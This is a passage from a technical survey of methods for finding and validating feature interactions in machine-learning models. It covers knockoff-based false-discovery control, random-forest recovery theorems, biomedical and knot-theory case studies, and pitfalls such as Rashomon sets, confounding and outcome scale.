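| No interactions | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| No interactions, some features correlated | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| One interaction, with near-copies of its features | 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.12 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 |

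On the ten functions, Diamond met its target of 0.2, as its developers had reported. But where only individual effects existed, it reported interactions in 65% to 90% of the runs. With trees, both features had individual effects in 96% of the false pairs, a case the derivation leaves out. Gao and Sun explain that the model fits curved effects such as sin x6 and x7² imperfectly and leaves a small artificial interaction between the two features. Pairs with copies have no matching remainder. A few such false pairs make up a smaller share of a list that also contains many true ones, which may be why the original simulations did not reveal the problem.

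Diamond's power on the ten functions is low partly because the benchmark counts some pairs with little or no interaction as true. Of its 104 true pairs, 40 have an interaction smaller than 2% of the function's standard deviation, and two of these have none for features between 0 and 1. Diamond found 45% to 47% of the 64 stronger pairs.

LENS uses new data instead of artificial copies. It trains two models on separate parts of the data and computes a table of each feature pair's joint effect, excluding the features' individual effects. It then tests on a third part whether the second model reproduces the pattern found by the first. In data on French car insurance, vehicle age and region formed the fifth-strongest interaction in the first model, but the second reproduced only 3% of its pattern, so LENS rejected it. The reproduced pattern must also exceed a minimum strength, by default 2% of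 the spread of the predictions. Without that minimum, LENS reported interactions in almost every run on data that had none.

LENS has a theorem showing that it controls the FDR as the sample grows, but under a different definition of a false finding, which is an interaction that does not recur with sufficient strength in the second model. An interaction that both models learn for the same wrong reason therefore does not count as false. In the last row of the table, two features interact and two others are noisy copies of them, with a correlation of 0.9. The tree models learned the interaction partly through these copies, and LENS reported the true pair together with two false ones in 19 of 20 runs. Gao and Sun also chose the minimum strength after pilot runs, which makes the clean results in the other rows somewhat less surprising.

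### When nobody knows the feature distribution

Even the theorem for single features assumes that the joint distribution of the features is known. *Controlled Variable Selection from Summary Statistics Only?* argues that this assumption suits genetics, where reference panels and good models describe how neighbouring variants vary together. For a table of hospital measurements, researchers usually have to estimate the distribution from the table itself.

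Errors in this estimate can cause false discoveries. Suppose x1 affects the outcome, and x2 does not but is correlated with x1. An imperfect model may use x2 as a substitute for x1. If the copy of x2 lacks the correlation with x1, the model cannot use the copy in the same way, so x2 wrongly looks more important than its copy.

A common shortcut matches only the means and covariances. *Penalized Cumulative Probability Model for a Continuous Outcome Subject to Detection Limits* notes that this satisfies the swapping condition exactly only if the features are jointly Gaussian. For other features, FDR control is approximate. *Knockoffs Inference under Privacy Constraints* (2025) proves that, for its own procedure, FDR control still holds in large samples if the approximate statistics are close enough to those from ideal copies. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), researchers are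 also studying whether an accurate model of the outcome can make up for a wrong feature distribution. These results cover single features, and extending them to Diamond would first require a theorem for pairs.

### DeepROCK and later work on neural networks

Diamond grew out of an earlier method by three of its four authors. Chen, Noble and Lu (2023), in *DeepROCK*, introduced the use of knockoffs for interactions in feedforward networks. DeepROCK has the same competing weights in its first layer and a similar cut-off, but it corrects for individual effects by division:

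corrected score = |e_ij| / √|e_i · e_j|.

In simulations with the same ten functions, the uncorrected scores detected nearly all true interactions but did not control the FDR. The corrected scores kept the FDR far below the target of 0.2. Removing the competing weights lowered power considerably.

However, division can exaggerate weak pairs. A pair with an interaction score of 4 and single-feature scores of 16 and 4 gets 4/8 = 0.5. A pair of noise features with an interaction score of 0.02 and single-feature scores of 0.01 gets 2 and ranks higher. Gao and Sun prove that Friedman's H² reverses rankings in this way. This older interaction measure also divides by a quantity that includes the individual effects. Diamond's regression avoids the division and also works with models other than feedforward networks.

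More recent work on knockoffs for deep networks mostly selects single features. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) adds a penalty that pushes weights towards zero and measures a weight's importance by the largest penalty at which it stays nonzero. Its first filter uses only the weights leaving each input, the second includes later layers, and the third trains the network repeatedly and selects features by vote. Finding the penalties requires many rounds of training. *SelectPFN* avoids training a new network for every dataset by using a pretrained one. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies knockoffs to the internal features that sparse autoencoders extract from a network. None of these methods tests whether two features interact.

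### A recovery theorem for random forests

For another class of models there is a theorem about the interactions themselves. Behr, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Boolean interaction recovery from tree ensemble obtained via random forests*, study data in which the expected outcome is a sum of threshold rules:

E(Y | X) = β0 + Σ_j β_j · Π 1(X_k ≤ γ_k), with k running over the features in S_j.

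The expression 1(X_k ≤ γ_k) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so each rule contributes only when all its conditions hold. A condition can also have the form X_k ≥ γ_k. Rules like these are a simplified picture of biological processes in which several molecules must each cross a threshold.

A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which splits the data on one feature at a time. Behr and colleagues measure how strongly a set of conditions belongs together by following a random path from the top of a random tree, turning left or right with equal probability at each split. The depth-weighted prevalence of the set is the probability that the path contains every condition in the set, counting only splits that improve the fit by more than a small threshold.

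Suppose the outcome is 1 if x1 and x2 are both at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With unlimited data, half the trees split on x1 first and half on x2. In both kinds of tree, a path contains "x1 low" and "x2 low" with probability 1/4. The combination "x1 low" and "x2 high" also has probability 1/4 in trees that start with x1. But trees that start with x2 stop after "x2 high", because the outcome is then certain to be 0. Their paths never contain this combination, so its probability across all trees is 1/8.

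Behr and colleagues prove that the prevalence of a set of m conditions cannot exceed 2⁻ᵐ. As the sample grows, only true interactions and their unions approach this limit, provided the threshold for counting a split is small enough. With suitable settings, an algorithm that reports the sets near the limit will, with probability approaching 1, find every interaction up to a chosen size and report nothing else except unions of interactions. This is stronger than controlling an average error rate, because it also rules out missed interactions.

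It also needs much stronger assumptions. The knockoff theorem allows the outcome to depend on the features in any way, whereas this one requires the threshold model. The features must be independent, and no feature can belong to two interactions. The number of relevant features must stay bounded as the sample grows, and each split must choose from a random subset that is neither too small nor too close to the full set. The ban on shared features is necessary because interactions may otherwise be ambiguous. For example, the rule "both low or both high" contributes exactly as much as 1 minus the rule "one low and the other high", so one cannot tell from the data which pair of conditions is the real one.

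The theorem gives no guarantee for a particular sample size, and larger interactions need exponentially more data. In simulations with 20 features and 1,000 samples, the algorithm almost always recovered a single interaction of two to four features. When there were two interactions, it usually recovered both if each had two features, but rarely if each had three or four. Performance fell when features were strongly correlated, when interactions shared features, or when the noise had extreme values. Iterative random forests, the practical method that inspired the theorem, add steps that the proof does not cover, such as reweighting the features and repeating the search on resampled data.

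## How researchers turn explanations into hypotheses

A laboratory that receives a list of interactions still has to decide what each one means and how to test it. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, describe a procedure for doing this in mathematics, and projects in biology follow similar steps. Different guarantees help at different points:

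1. Train a model and check it on data it has not seen. A proof about the network does not help here, because a network can have provable interactions and still predict no better than chance.
2. Extract interactions from the model. A verifier, a proven bound on a score or an additive design can rule out errors by the explanation method.
3. Choose which interactions to pursue. Control of the false discovery rate limits the expected share of false ones on the shortlist.
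4. Restate an interaction as a claim about the domain, with a population, an outcome and a direction. A formula that covers a whole region can make the claim more precise, because it shows exactly where the network's prediction is certain.
5. Compare the claim with known results.
6. Test it on new data or by experiment. In mathematics, look for a proof or a counterexample.

A guarantee about the model doesn't replace the last two steps, and researchers often repeat earlier ones. Davies and colleagues point out that if a model predicts poorly, a relation may still exist but be too complicated for that model to learn. If it predicts well, that is evidence of a relation only in the kind of data sampled.

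### Diamond's biomedical findings

Diamond uses artificial copies of the features to control the false discovery rate. Chen and colleagues applied it to three biomedical datasets, then searched databases and the literature for evidence on the highest-ranked feature pairs. The table shows the main pairs they discuss.

| Data | Pair | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Body mass index (BMI), triglycerides | High values of both go with a higher risk of diabetes |
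| Diabetes | Blood pressure, HDL cholesterol | HDL goes with high blood pressure in one group of people |
| Diabetes | Age, sex | Men tend to receive a diagnosis at a younger age |
| Fruit fly | Twist with Zelda, Bicoid or Krüppel | Known physical interactions |
| Fruit fly | Twist, Snail | Snail represses the genes that Twist targets |
| Fruit fly | Twist with Zeste or Dichaete | Only indirect links through other proteins |
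| Mortality | Sex, sedimentation rate of the blood | Sex changes how strongly the rate is associated with mortality |
| Mortality | Creatinine, urea nitrogen | Their ratio is associated with mortality |
| Mortality | Urea nitrogen with potassium or sedimentation rate | Only indirect links |

The diabetes data cover 442 patients, with ten features each and disease progression after a year as the outcome. With three types of model, Diamond reported an interaction between BMI and triglycerides, in which higher triglycerides strengthened the effect of BMI. With a transformer, it reported two other pairs instead.

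The literature supports the diabetes pairs less than it seems to. If high BMI and high triglycerides each raise the risk of diabetes, people with both will have a higher risk even if the effects add up without interacting. The evidence on blood pressure and HDL covers only how the two relate to each other, so it doesn't show their joint effect on diabetes.

The fruit-fly data allow a better test, because other researchers had already compiled a list of physical interactions in the early embryo. The features measure how strongly 23 transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) and 13 chemical modifications of DNA's packaging proteins occur at each of 7,809 stretches of DNA. The outcome is whether the stretch drives a pattern of gene activity in the embryo. Three of Diamond's top five pairs were on the list when it was used with an ordinary feedforward network or tree models,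 four when it was used with a factorization machine, and all five when it was used with a transformer. Two methods based on p-values had no listed pair in their top five.

Twist and Snail were not on the list as a pair, but the direction of their interaction fits earlier research. In the network, a high Twist value weakens Snail's contribution. The two proteins bind to very similar DNA sequences, and when one is bound, the other cannot bind.

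Chen and colleagues explain the pairs without direct support as transitive interactions. For example, Twist interacts with six proteins that also interact with Zeste, so they consider it plausible that Twist and Zeste interact. They say that Diamond cannot distinguish transitive interactions from direct ones, and that both fit the definition of non-additivity. But a chain of interactions is not enough to meet that definition. In x1·x2 + x2·x3, both x1 and x3 interact with x2, but their mixed difference is always zero. x1 and x3 may appear to interact if x2 is missing from the data. If x2 always equals x1, the sum becomes x1² + x1·x3. The transitive explanation is also hard to refute, because well-studied proteins have so many known partners that some chain probably connects most of them.

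The mortality data come from a US health survey of 14,407 people in the early 1970s, of whom 4,785 had died by 1992. Three of Diamond's top ten pairs had direct support in the literature. The most convincing is creatinine and urea nitrogen, both measures of how well the kidneys work. In the network, high urea nitrogen raised the risk further once creatinine passed a certain level. The earlier research also concerned their joint effect, since it studied the ratio of the two.

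Except with the fruit-fly list, Chen and colleagues started with a reported pair and searched for evidence to support it. They do not report how often the same search would support a randomly chosen pair. They also ran no new experiments, so these results are still hypotheses. According to UW-Madison, Yang Lu's laboratory next plans to develop tools for identifying causal relationships.

### Gene interactions found with random forests

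Geneticists call an interaction between genes epistasis. Several projects have searched for it with random forests rather than neural networks. *Learning epistatic polygenic phenotypes with Boolean interactions* introduces a pipeline called epiTree. The pipeline first selects genetic variants using estimates of gene expression in the relevant tissue. An iterative random forest then searches the training data for combinations of variants that may interact. Finally, epiTree uses separate test data to estimate whether allowing the variants to interact improves the predictions.

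The paper applies epiTree to the UK Biobank, a database with genetic and health data on about half a million people. For red hair, epiTree recovered known interactions around the gene MC1R and found new ones. For multiple sclerosis, its highest-ranked interactions were new, but they involved HLA-DRB1, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. The red-hair result is mainly a check on the method. The multiple sclerosis interactions are hypotheses, and the paper suggests using such rankings to decide which experiments to run.

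Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, also tested predicted interactions in heart cells. Cardiac hypertrophy is a thickening of the heart muscle that increases the risk of heart failure. They used genetic variants and heart scans from 29,661 people in the UK Biobank. A neural network measured the mass of the left ventricle on each scan, but a random forest found the interactions.

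The genetic data contained about 15 million variants, which form more than 100 trillion pairs. To make the search manageable, Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,405 variants that were individually most strongly associated with ventricular mass. This probably excluded interactions between variants that have little effect alone. They then trained the forest to distinguish people with high ventricular mass from people with low mass, leaving out those in the middle.

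The forest was the most accurate method Wang and colleagues tried, but it was right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With such a weak signal, a forest can easily pick up noise, so they kept only interactions that stayed stable under three definitions of "high" and "low", and used a permutation test to rank them. Behr and colleagues' theorem on recovering interactions from random forests gives no guarantee here, because it requires features to be independent, and neighbouring variants are correlated.

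Three interactions remained, between a region of DNA in or near the gene CCDC141 and regions near the genes IGF1R, TTN and TNKS. A standard analysis, which tests one variant at a time, had found no significant effect for any of the variants linked to IGF1R.

The hypothesis was that these genes jointly affect the growth of heart muscle cells. Euan Ashley, who led the project, says researchers have to "go into cells and actually manipulate those genes" to show causality (Kay 2026, *Behind the Science*). The team grew heart muscle cells from the stem cells of people with and without an inherited form of hypertrophy. They used small pieces of RNA to silence genes individually and in pairs, then pumped the cells through narrow channels past a high-speed camera to measure their size. The table gives the results for CCDC141 and IGF1R, the forest's highest-ranked pair.

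| Reduction in median cell size | Healthy cells | Diseased cells |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC141 silenced | none | 3.2% |
| IGF1R silenced | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| Sum of the two | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both silenced | 9.3% | 8.5% |

In healthy cells, silencing both genes reduced cell size by 2.7 percentage points more than the sum of the separate effects, which is evidence of an interaction. In diseased cells, the two effects added up. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report a non-additive effect in both kinds of cell, with p-values below 0.0001. The non-additive effect in diseased cells may lie elsewhere in the distribution of cell sizes, since silencing both genes had a stronger effect on larger cells. They also report a non-additive effect for CCDC141 and TTN.

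The experiment shows that these genes affect cell size, but it does not fully test the original prediction. The forest found interactions between regions of DNA, which Wang and colleagues named after the nearest genes. Of the variants in or correlated with the CCDC141 region, only 14% are known to affect how active CCDC141 is, while more than half touch TTN when the DNA folds, so some may act through a different gene. The experiment also measured cell size in a dish, which is only a substitute for a person's heart mass.

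The 2023 experiments also did not test the predicted interaction with TNKS or any randomly chosen pairs of genes. Without random pairs, it is hard to know how often a pair that the forest had not selected would show a similar effect. Kay reports that silencing any two of CCDC141, TTN and IGF1R reduced cell enlargement. The forest had not predicted the pair TTN and IGF1R in 2023, but a decrease alone does not show that two genes interact.

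No one has independently replicated the genetic findings. Wang and colleagues say that no other large group had both genetic data and heart scans. They studied only White British participants. They found supporting evidence in tissue from 313 human hearts, where the activity of CCDC141 and TTN was strongly correlated. The journal version, *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (2025), reports that such connections are weaker in failing hearts. But genes can be active together without having a non-additive effect, so this evidence is weaker than the cell experiment.

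### A theorem about knots

In another project, an explanation of a neural network led to a theorem. A mathematical knot is a closed curve in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians compare knots using invariants, which are quantities that equivalent knots share. Some invariants, such as the signature σ, which is a whole number, come from algebra, while others, such as the hyperbolic volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Davies and colleagues suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds.

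The dataset contained invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. A network with three hidden layers of 300 units learned to predict a knot's signature from geometric measurements. It predicted the signature correctly for 78% of knots outside its training data, compared with a baseline of 25%, and its errors never exceeded 2.

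To explain the network, they scored each feature by averaging the absolute value of the prediction error's gradient with respect to that feature over all examples. The real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ and a real number λ scored highest. These numbers describe a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot. A new network that received only these three features was as accurate as the original, which shows that they contain nearly all the information the original had used.

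The mathematicians on the team then worked out how the features combine. They defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ·a / (a² + b²), where μ = a + bi.

The features interact in this formula because the effect of changing λ depends on a and b. The gradient scores rate each feature separately, so they could not reveal the formula. A linear model with the slope as its only input also reached 78%.

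Their first conjecture was that, for some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁·vol(K) + c₂,

where vol is the hyperbolic volume. Several large datasets supported this conjecture, but it was false. The team found counterexamples by joining the ends of specially constructed braids. They then replaced the conjecture with a statement that also involves the injectivity radius, inj, another feature with a high gradient score:

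|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³.

*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) contains the proof. In the computed examples, c has to be at least 0.23392, and Davies and colleagues think it might be at most 0.3.

The Association for Mathematical Research's *Artificial Intelligence in Knot Theory* notes that many other conjectures based on simple knots have failed when mathematicians looked at more complicated ones. It adds that the knots available for training may differ from knots in general. Proving the network's explanation correct would not have prevented the mistake, because the network had learned from ordinary knots and the counterexamples were unusual.

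The project comes from an earlier period of AI in mathematics, when a network found a pattern and people did the remaining work. AI systems have since begun to solve major open problems themselves. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Researchers still use interpretable networks to look for conjectures, which the lectures also cover.

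### What formally verified explanations suggest

The formulas for the heart attack network contain relations that a cardiologist could consider, such as the one between age and blood pressure that Labbaf and colleagues plotted. The formula covers one patient's values for the other features, so a cardiologist would first need to know whether the same relation appears for other patients. A hypothesis might then be that, among patients of the same age, those with lower blood pressure have a higher risk of a heart attack. This unexpected relation might arise because some patients with heart disease were taking drugs that lower blood pressure. Checking this would require data on their treatment.

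For the obesity network, Labbaf and colleagues report the formulas' lengths and computation times. They do not discuss any particular relation between features, so these results do not yet give a nutritionist a hypothesis to test.

Leopardi and colleagues extract the longest line segment from each region to help physicians. They warn that this segment means little if the region is nearly spherical, because its longest direction is then hardly longer than the others. Four of their plotted examples had nearly spherical regions. They did not study whether physicians found the segments useful.

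Neither paper reports a test of a hypothesis on new patients or in a laboratory. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues' July 2026 summary of the work, *Using Craig Interpolation for Explanation of Neural Networks*, also reports no such test and refers only to computational case studies. Other researchers may have run one, but these papers do not mention it.

A first test could be fairly simple because each formula defines an exact region. Researchers could take records from another hospital, find the patients who satisfy the formula and check how many had heart disease. However, each formula covers so little of the domain that they might find very few such patients, so they would probably need to combine many formulas or use a large set of records.

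### What confirmed the hypotheses

The table compares the projects by how researchers selected their findings and what evidence they then obtained.

| Project | Model | Basis for selection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Several types | Estimated false discovery rate | Earlier research |
| epiTree | Random forest | Significance tests | Held-out data and known genes |
| Cardiac hypertrophy | Random forest | Stability checks and a permutation test | Gene silencing in heart cells |
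| Knots | Neural network | Gradient scores and mathematicians' judgement | Mathematical proof |
| Heart attack risk | Neural network | Proven formulas | No test reported |

The strongest evidence came from the projects on cardiac hypertrophy and knots, although neither had a formal guarantee for its explanations. Both teams could test their own hypotheses, which may have mattered more than their choice of explanation method. Ashley's laboratory could silence genes in heart cells, and the knot project included mathematicians who could prove theorems.

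Guarantees may still be useful, since these are only a few projects. The value of a guarantee depends partly on how much work it takes to test a false hypothesis. In the knot project, a computer could generate almost 36,000 braids to look for counterexamples. Biologists can test far fewer gene pairs, so a reliable shortlist is more useful to them. In the heart project, a proof about the forest could have ruled out errors in extracting its interactions. But the forest's accuracy was only 55%, so the greater risk was that it had learned noise, which error control addresses more directly.

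## From a fact about the network to a claim about the world

Even if a verifier proves that a network uses a patient's age and blood pressure jointly, the two may not interact in patients. Another network with the same accuracy might use them separately, or the proof might depend on combinations of values that no patient has. A hidden cause might also produce the pattern, and the interaction might disappear when doctors measure risk on a different scale.

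### Equally accurate networks can use different interactions

In the small network F = h1 − 4·h2, the unit h2 is active only where x2 exceeds x1 + x3. If no record in the data lies in that region, the additive score 2x1 + x3 equals F on every record, and no test on these data can distinguish the two. Yet a verifier would prove that F contains an interaction and that the additive score does not.

Researchers call the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains that noisy data enlarge this set because users must choose among simpler models, and a larger share of those are about equally good.

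*Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied how interaction scores vary among models that perform about equally well. One of its examples is finding a root of ax² + bx + c. Both (−b + √(b² − 4ac))/2a and (−b − √(b² − 4ac))/2a are correct, but the mixed difference of b and c has opposite signs in the two formulas.

They also examined models that predict whether defendants in Florida will reoffend. They scored each pair of features by the rise in error from replacing both with unrelated values, minus the rises from replacing each alone. Among networks whose error was within 0.05 of a reference network's, the score for age and juvenile crimes ranged from −0.0017 to 0.0025. The ranges for age paired with race, prior offences, gender or current charge also included zero.

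However, Li and colleagues generated the alternatives by multiplying the inputs of one trained network by constants. If the inputs can take any value and no constant is zero, this changes the strength of an interaction but cannot create or remove one. The score also measures errors instead of outputs, so it can be nonzero without any interaction. With the root-mean-square error, a perfect additive model x1 + x2 of two independent features with variance 1 has a score of 2 − 2√2, or about −0.83. The ranges therefore show that the scores vary, but not that some of the networks lack the interaction.

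Another experiment by Li and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. In an accurate network with 40 features, a true interaction ranked above a false one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the network did not preserve the true interactions. But the ranking apparently came from Neural Interaction Detection, which is based only on the weights, so it may have missed interactions that the network used. Computing mixed differences could have settled part of this question.

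The disagreement is well documented for single features. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity can select different genes.

One remedy is to trust only what many good models agree on. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes methods that report the range of a feature's importance across the Rashomon set, and *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2023) looks for a consensus among the set's members. But computing the whole set is generally intractable for neural networks (*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, 2026), so researchers can compare only the models their training procedure reaches, which may leave out a lot. In the Florida data, the ranges Li and colleagues found by deliberate search were 85 to 206 times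 as wide as those from retraining with different random starting weights.

Gao and Sun provide the best evidence that agreement between models helps with interactions. Their method, LENS, compares two models trained on separate data. They applied it to 678,013 French car insurance policies, using boosted decision trees. The strongest interaction was between vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern in the first of five random splits of the data. Both models also learned large regional corrections for new cars, but the corrections did not match, so LENS rejected the pair of vehicle age and region. Eleven pairs passed in at least four of the five splits, including all five that an earlier actuarial study had identified.

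The models have to agree on the pattern as well as the strength. On simulated data with three true interactions, when Gao and Sun kept every pair that was strong in both models without comparing the patterns, about half the reported pairs were false, compared with 1% for the full method. On two credit datasets, where the interactions were weak, the lists from different splits overlapped by only 5% and 21%.

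A verifier could make such comparisons stricter. For example, it could try to prove for each of ten networks that the mixed difference of two features is positive throughout the same region. Even if every proof succeeded, the networks might share an error because they learned from the same kind of data.

### Inputs that never occur

A proof covers every input in a region, including 20-year-olds with 30 years of employment. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, analyse a direct remedy, which is to add a detector that decides whether an input is realistic. A set S is then sufficient if

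detector(z) = 1 implies class(z) = class(x), for every input z with z_i = x_i for all i in S.

Suppose that in realistic inputs to the small network, x1 and x2 differ by at most 1. Without this restriction, no single feature was sufficient at (1, 1, 3). Fixing x3 = 3 failed because the class changes at (0, 4, 3), which the restriction rules out. Since x2 now cannot exceed x1 + 1, h2 stays off whenever x3 = 3, so x3 alone is sufficient. The pair x1 and x2 is also no longer contrastive, so the earlier proof that these two features interact in the predicted class depended on an unrealistic input.

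The detector can make explanations much harder to compute. The table shows how hard it is to find a smallest sufficient set when the features are binary and the detector is a neural network. A decision diagram here generalises a decision tree, and Σ2P is the class of problems of the form "there exists, such that for all".

| Model to explain | Without a detector | With a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | Σ2P-complete |
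| Decision diagram | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| ReLU network | Σ2P-complete | Σ2P-complete |

ReLU networks stay in the same class because the detector can be built into them. The combined network gives the observed class to every input the detector rejects and the original prediction to every other input. An ordinary verifier can then search it for counterexamples, though in practice this will usually take longer because the verifier has to handle both the original network and the detector.

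The proof then depends on the detector's accuracy, because the verifier may miss a genuine counterexample if the detector wrongly rejects a realistic input. Amir and colleagues assume that a detector exists, and warn that modelling how the features vary together is often harder than the original prediction task. Knockoffs have the same difficulty.

Mixed differences have a further problem with correlated features, because they need four inputs. Comparing ages 20 and 50 at 0 and 30 years of employment requires a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and no detector can supply data about such people. Smaller changes can help, such as comparing ages 50 and 55 at 20 and 25 years of employment. All four inputs are then realistic, but the result doesn't cover younger people.

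### Features that affect one another

When one feature changes, others may change with it. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, therefore combine the network with a causal model, a set of equations that describe how the features affect one another. They use a definition of "actual cause" by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of features is an actual cause of a prediction if:

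1. The features have their observed values, and the network makes the prediction.
2. Changing the features changes the prediction, if necessary while holding some other features at their observed values. The remaining features follow the causal model.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

In their example, a network estimates a loan applicant's risk of default at 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or above as high risk. The applicant has high expenses and a negative cash flow. Without the high expenses, the risk would be 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Changing the cash flow alone leaves the risk high, because in this applicant's causal model the change also creates an unsecured exposure. But if the exposure is held at its observed value, changing the cash flow brings the risk below 0.5, so negative cash flow is also a cause.

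The algorithm propagates bounds through the causal model and then through the network, so it can rule out many combinations at once and still find every minimal cause. It finished all tests with up to 28 features within 180 seconds each, but a third of the tests with 30 features timed out. Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that flags households in a US food assistance programme for a review of their benefits, using a causal model based on the programme's regulations. The median number of causes per household was 23. Treating the features as independent raised the median to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found that way were spurious according to the causal model.

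The method works only for yes-or-no features, and users have to supply the causal model. Features can also jointly cause a prediction without interacting in the network. Suppose the network uses only C, which is "yes" exactly when at least one of A and B is, and all three are "yes". Changing A or B alone leaves C the same, but changing both changes C and therefore the prediction. A and B together are then an actual cause of the prediction, although the network uses neither.

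### Confounding

These cause the network's prediction, but they may not cause the outcome. For example, high expenses may lead the network to flag a household without causing any error in its benefits.

Suppose two proteins, A and B, are each either low (0) or high (1), and a disease occurs exactly when both are high. In one world, the two proteins jointly cause the disease. In another, an infection with four stages determines both the protein levels and the disease. Each stage produces a different combination of levels, and the stage in which both are high also causes the disease. If the four combinations are equally common in both worlds, the data are identical, so a given training procedure produces the same networks. A network that has learned the score A·B has a provable mixed difference of 1 in both worlds, but a drug that lowers A prevents the disease only in the first.

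No analysis of the network, however rigorous, can distinguish these worlds. One remedy is to assume that the recorded features include every common cause of the outcome and the two features of interest, that those two do not affect the other features, and that the outcome does not affect any feature. The mixed difference of the expected outcome then gives the joint effect of changing both features. In the second world the first assumption is false because nobody recorded the stage of infection, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

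The other remedy is an experiment with four randomly assigned groups, where researchers change neither feature, only the first, only the second, or both. The mixed difference of the four average outcomes estimates the interaction. The gene-silencing experiment in heart cells compared the same four conditions.

Confounding matters less if the aim is only to predict. In the French insurance data, new cars of one brand had 0.45 claims per policy per year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of the same brand and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands. An insurer can use this interaction to set prices without knowing its cause, but a safety regulator would need to know whether the cause is the cars themselves or something else, such as who drives them when they are new.

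### The scale of the outcome

Whether two risk factors appear to strengthen or weaken each other can depend on the scale used to measure risk. For example, a disease might affect 1% of people with neither factor, 2% of those with only the first, 3% of those with only the second and 5% of those with both. In percentage points, the mixed difference is 5 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the factors strengthen each other. On a logarithmic scale, it is log 5 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1, or about −0.18, so they weaken each other.

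The right scale depends on the question. A health service should use percentage points to find out in which group removing the first factor would prevent the most cases, assuming that factor is a cause. Removal prevents two cases per 100 people who also have the second factor, but only one per 100 who do not. Insurers usually multiply the effects of different factors, so Gao and Sun test for interactions in the logarithm of the claim rate, where those effects are added.

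Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the outcomes. If a drug raises a score in women and lowers it in men, no such change can make its effect the same in both. Formulas can prove such an interaction when they guarantee class 1 at two opposite corners of a rectangle and class 2 at the other two.

The small network has no such reversal, but changing the scale of its output cannot remove its interactions either. With x2 at 4, its scores for high and low values of x1 and x3 are 12, 8, 4 and −16. With x2 at 0, they are 12, 8, 4 and 0. Suppose a new scale g removed the interaction of x1 and x3 in both cases. Then g(12) − g(8) would equal both g(4) − g(−16) and g(4) − g(0), so g(−16) would equal g(0), which is impossible if g preserves the order. These eight evaluations therefore prove that the interaction does not depend on the choice of scale.

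### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that explanations of neural networks have similar problems. It cites studies in which several types of method, including feature scores, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

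In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal values of the language model BERT. The classifiers beat guessing at every layer. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better. Much of the information is already in the words, and random layers do not destroy it.

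For a general test, they propose applying the same method to B randomised networks and computing

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

They see a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. They therefore propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions it should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. They would then report the uncertainty and every explanation that fits.

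Formal proofs avoid part of this objection. The mixed difference of −16 in the small network has no sampling error and is not an artifact of the method. This would be true even if the weights had been drawn at random. Choosing among explanations is still a problem, however. Delete-and-verify, for example, can return different sufficient sets depending on the order in which it tests the features.

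Proving that a network contains an interaction gives no evidence about the data, or even that the network has learned anything, because such proofs also succeed on random networks. Random ReLU networks usually contain interactions, since a single hidden unit that takes in two features and switches on or off within the domain is often enough to create one. SpEXplAIn could therefore extract valid formulas relating age and cholesterol from a network never trained on patient data.

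Comparing the trained network with others can provide that evidence, if the comparison suits the claim. A comparison with randomly weighted networks shows only whether training made a difference. Shuffling the outcomes before retraining is better, but it also removes the features' individual effects, which can create false interactions when the network learns them imperfectly. Gao and Sun describe an older test that avoids this problem. It fits an additive model to the data, simulates new outcomes from that model and retrains the network on them, so the new data contain individual effects but no interactions. For one pair chosen in advance, 20 retrainings may be enough, but a search through all pairs needs far more. Proven bounds on the interaction scores would ensure that differences between the networks do not come from errors in the scores.

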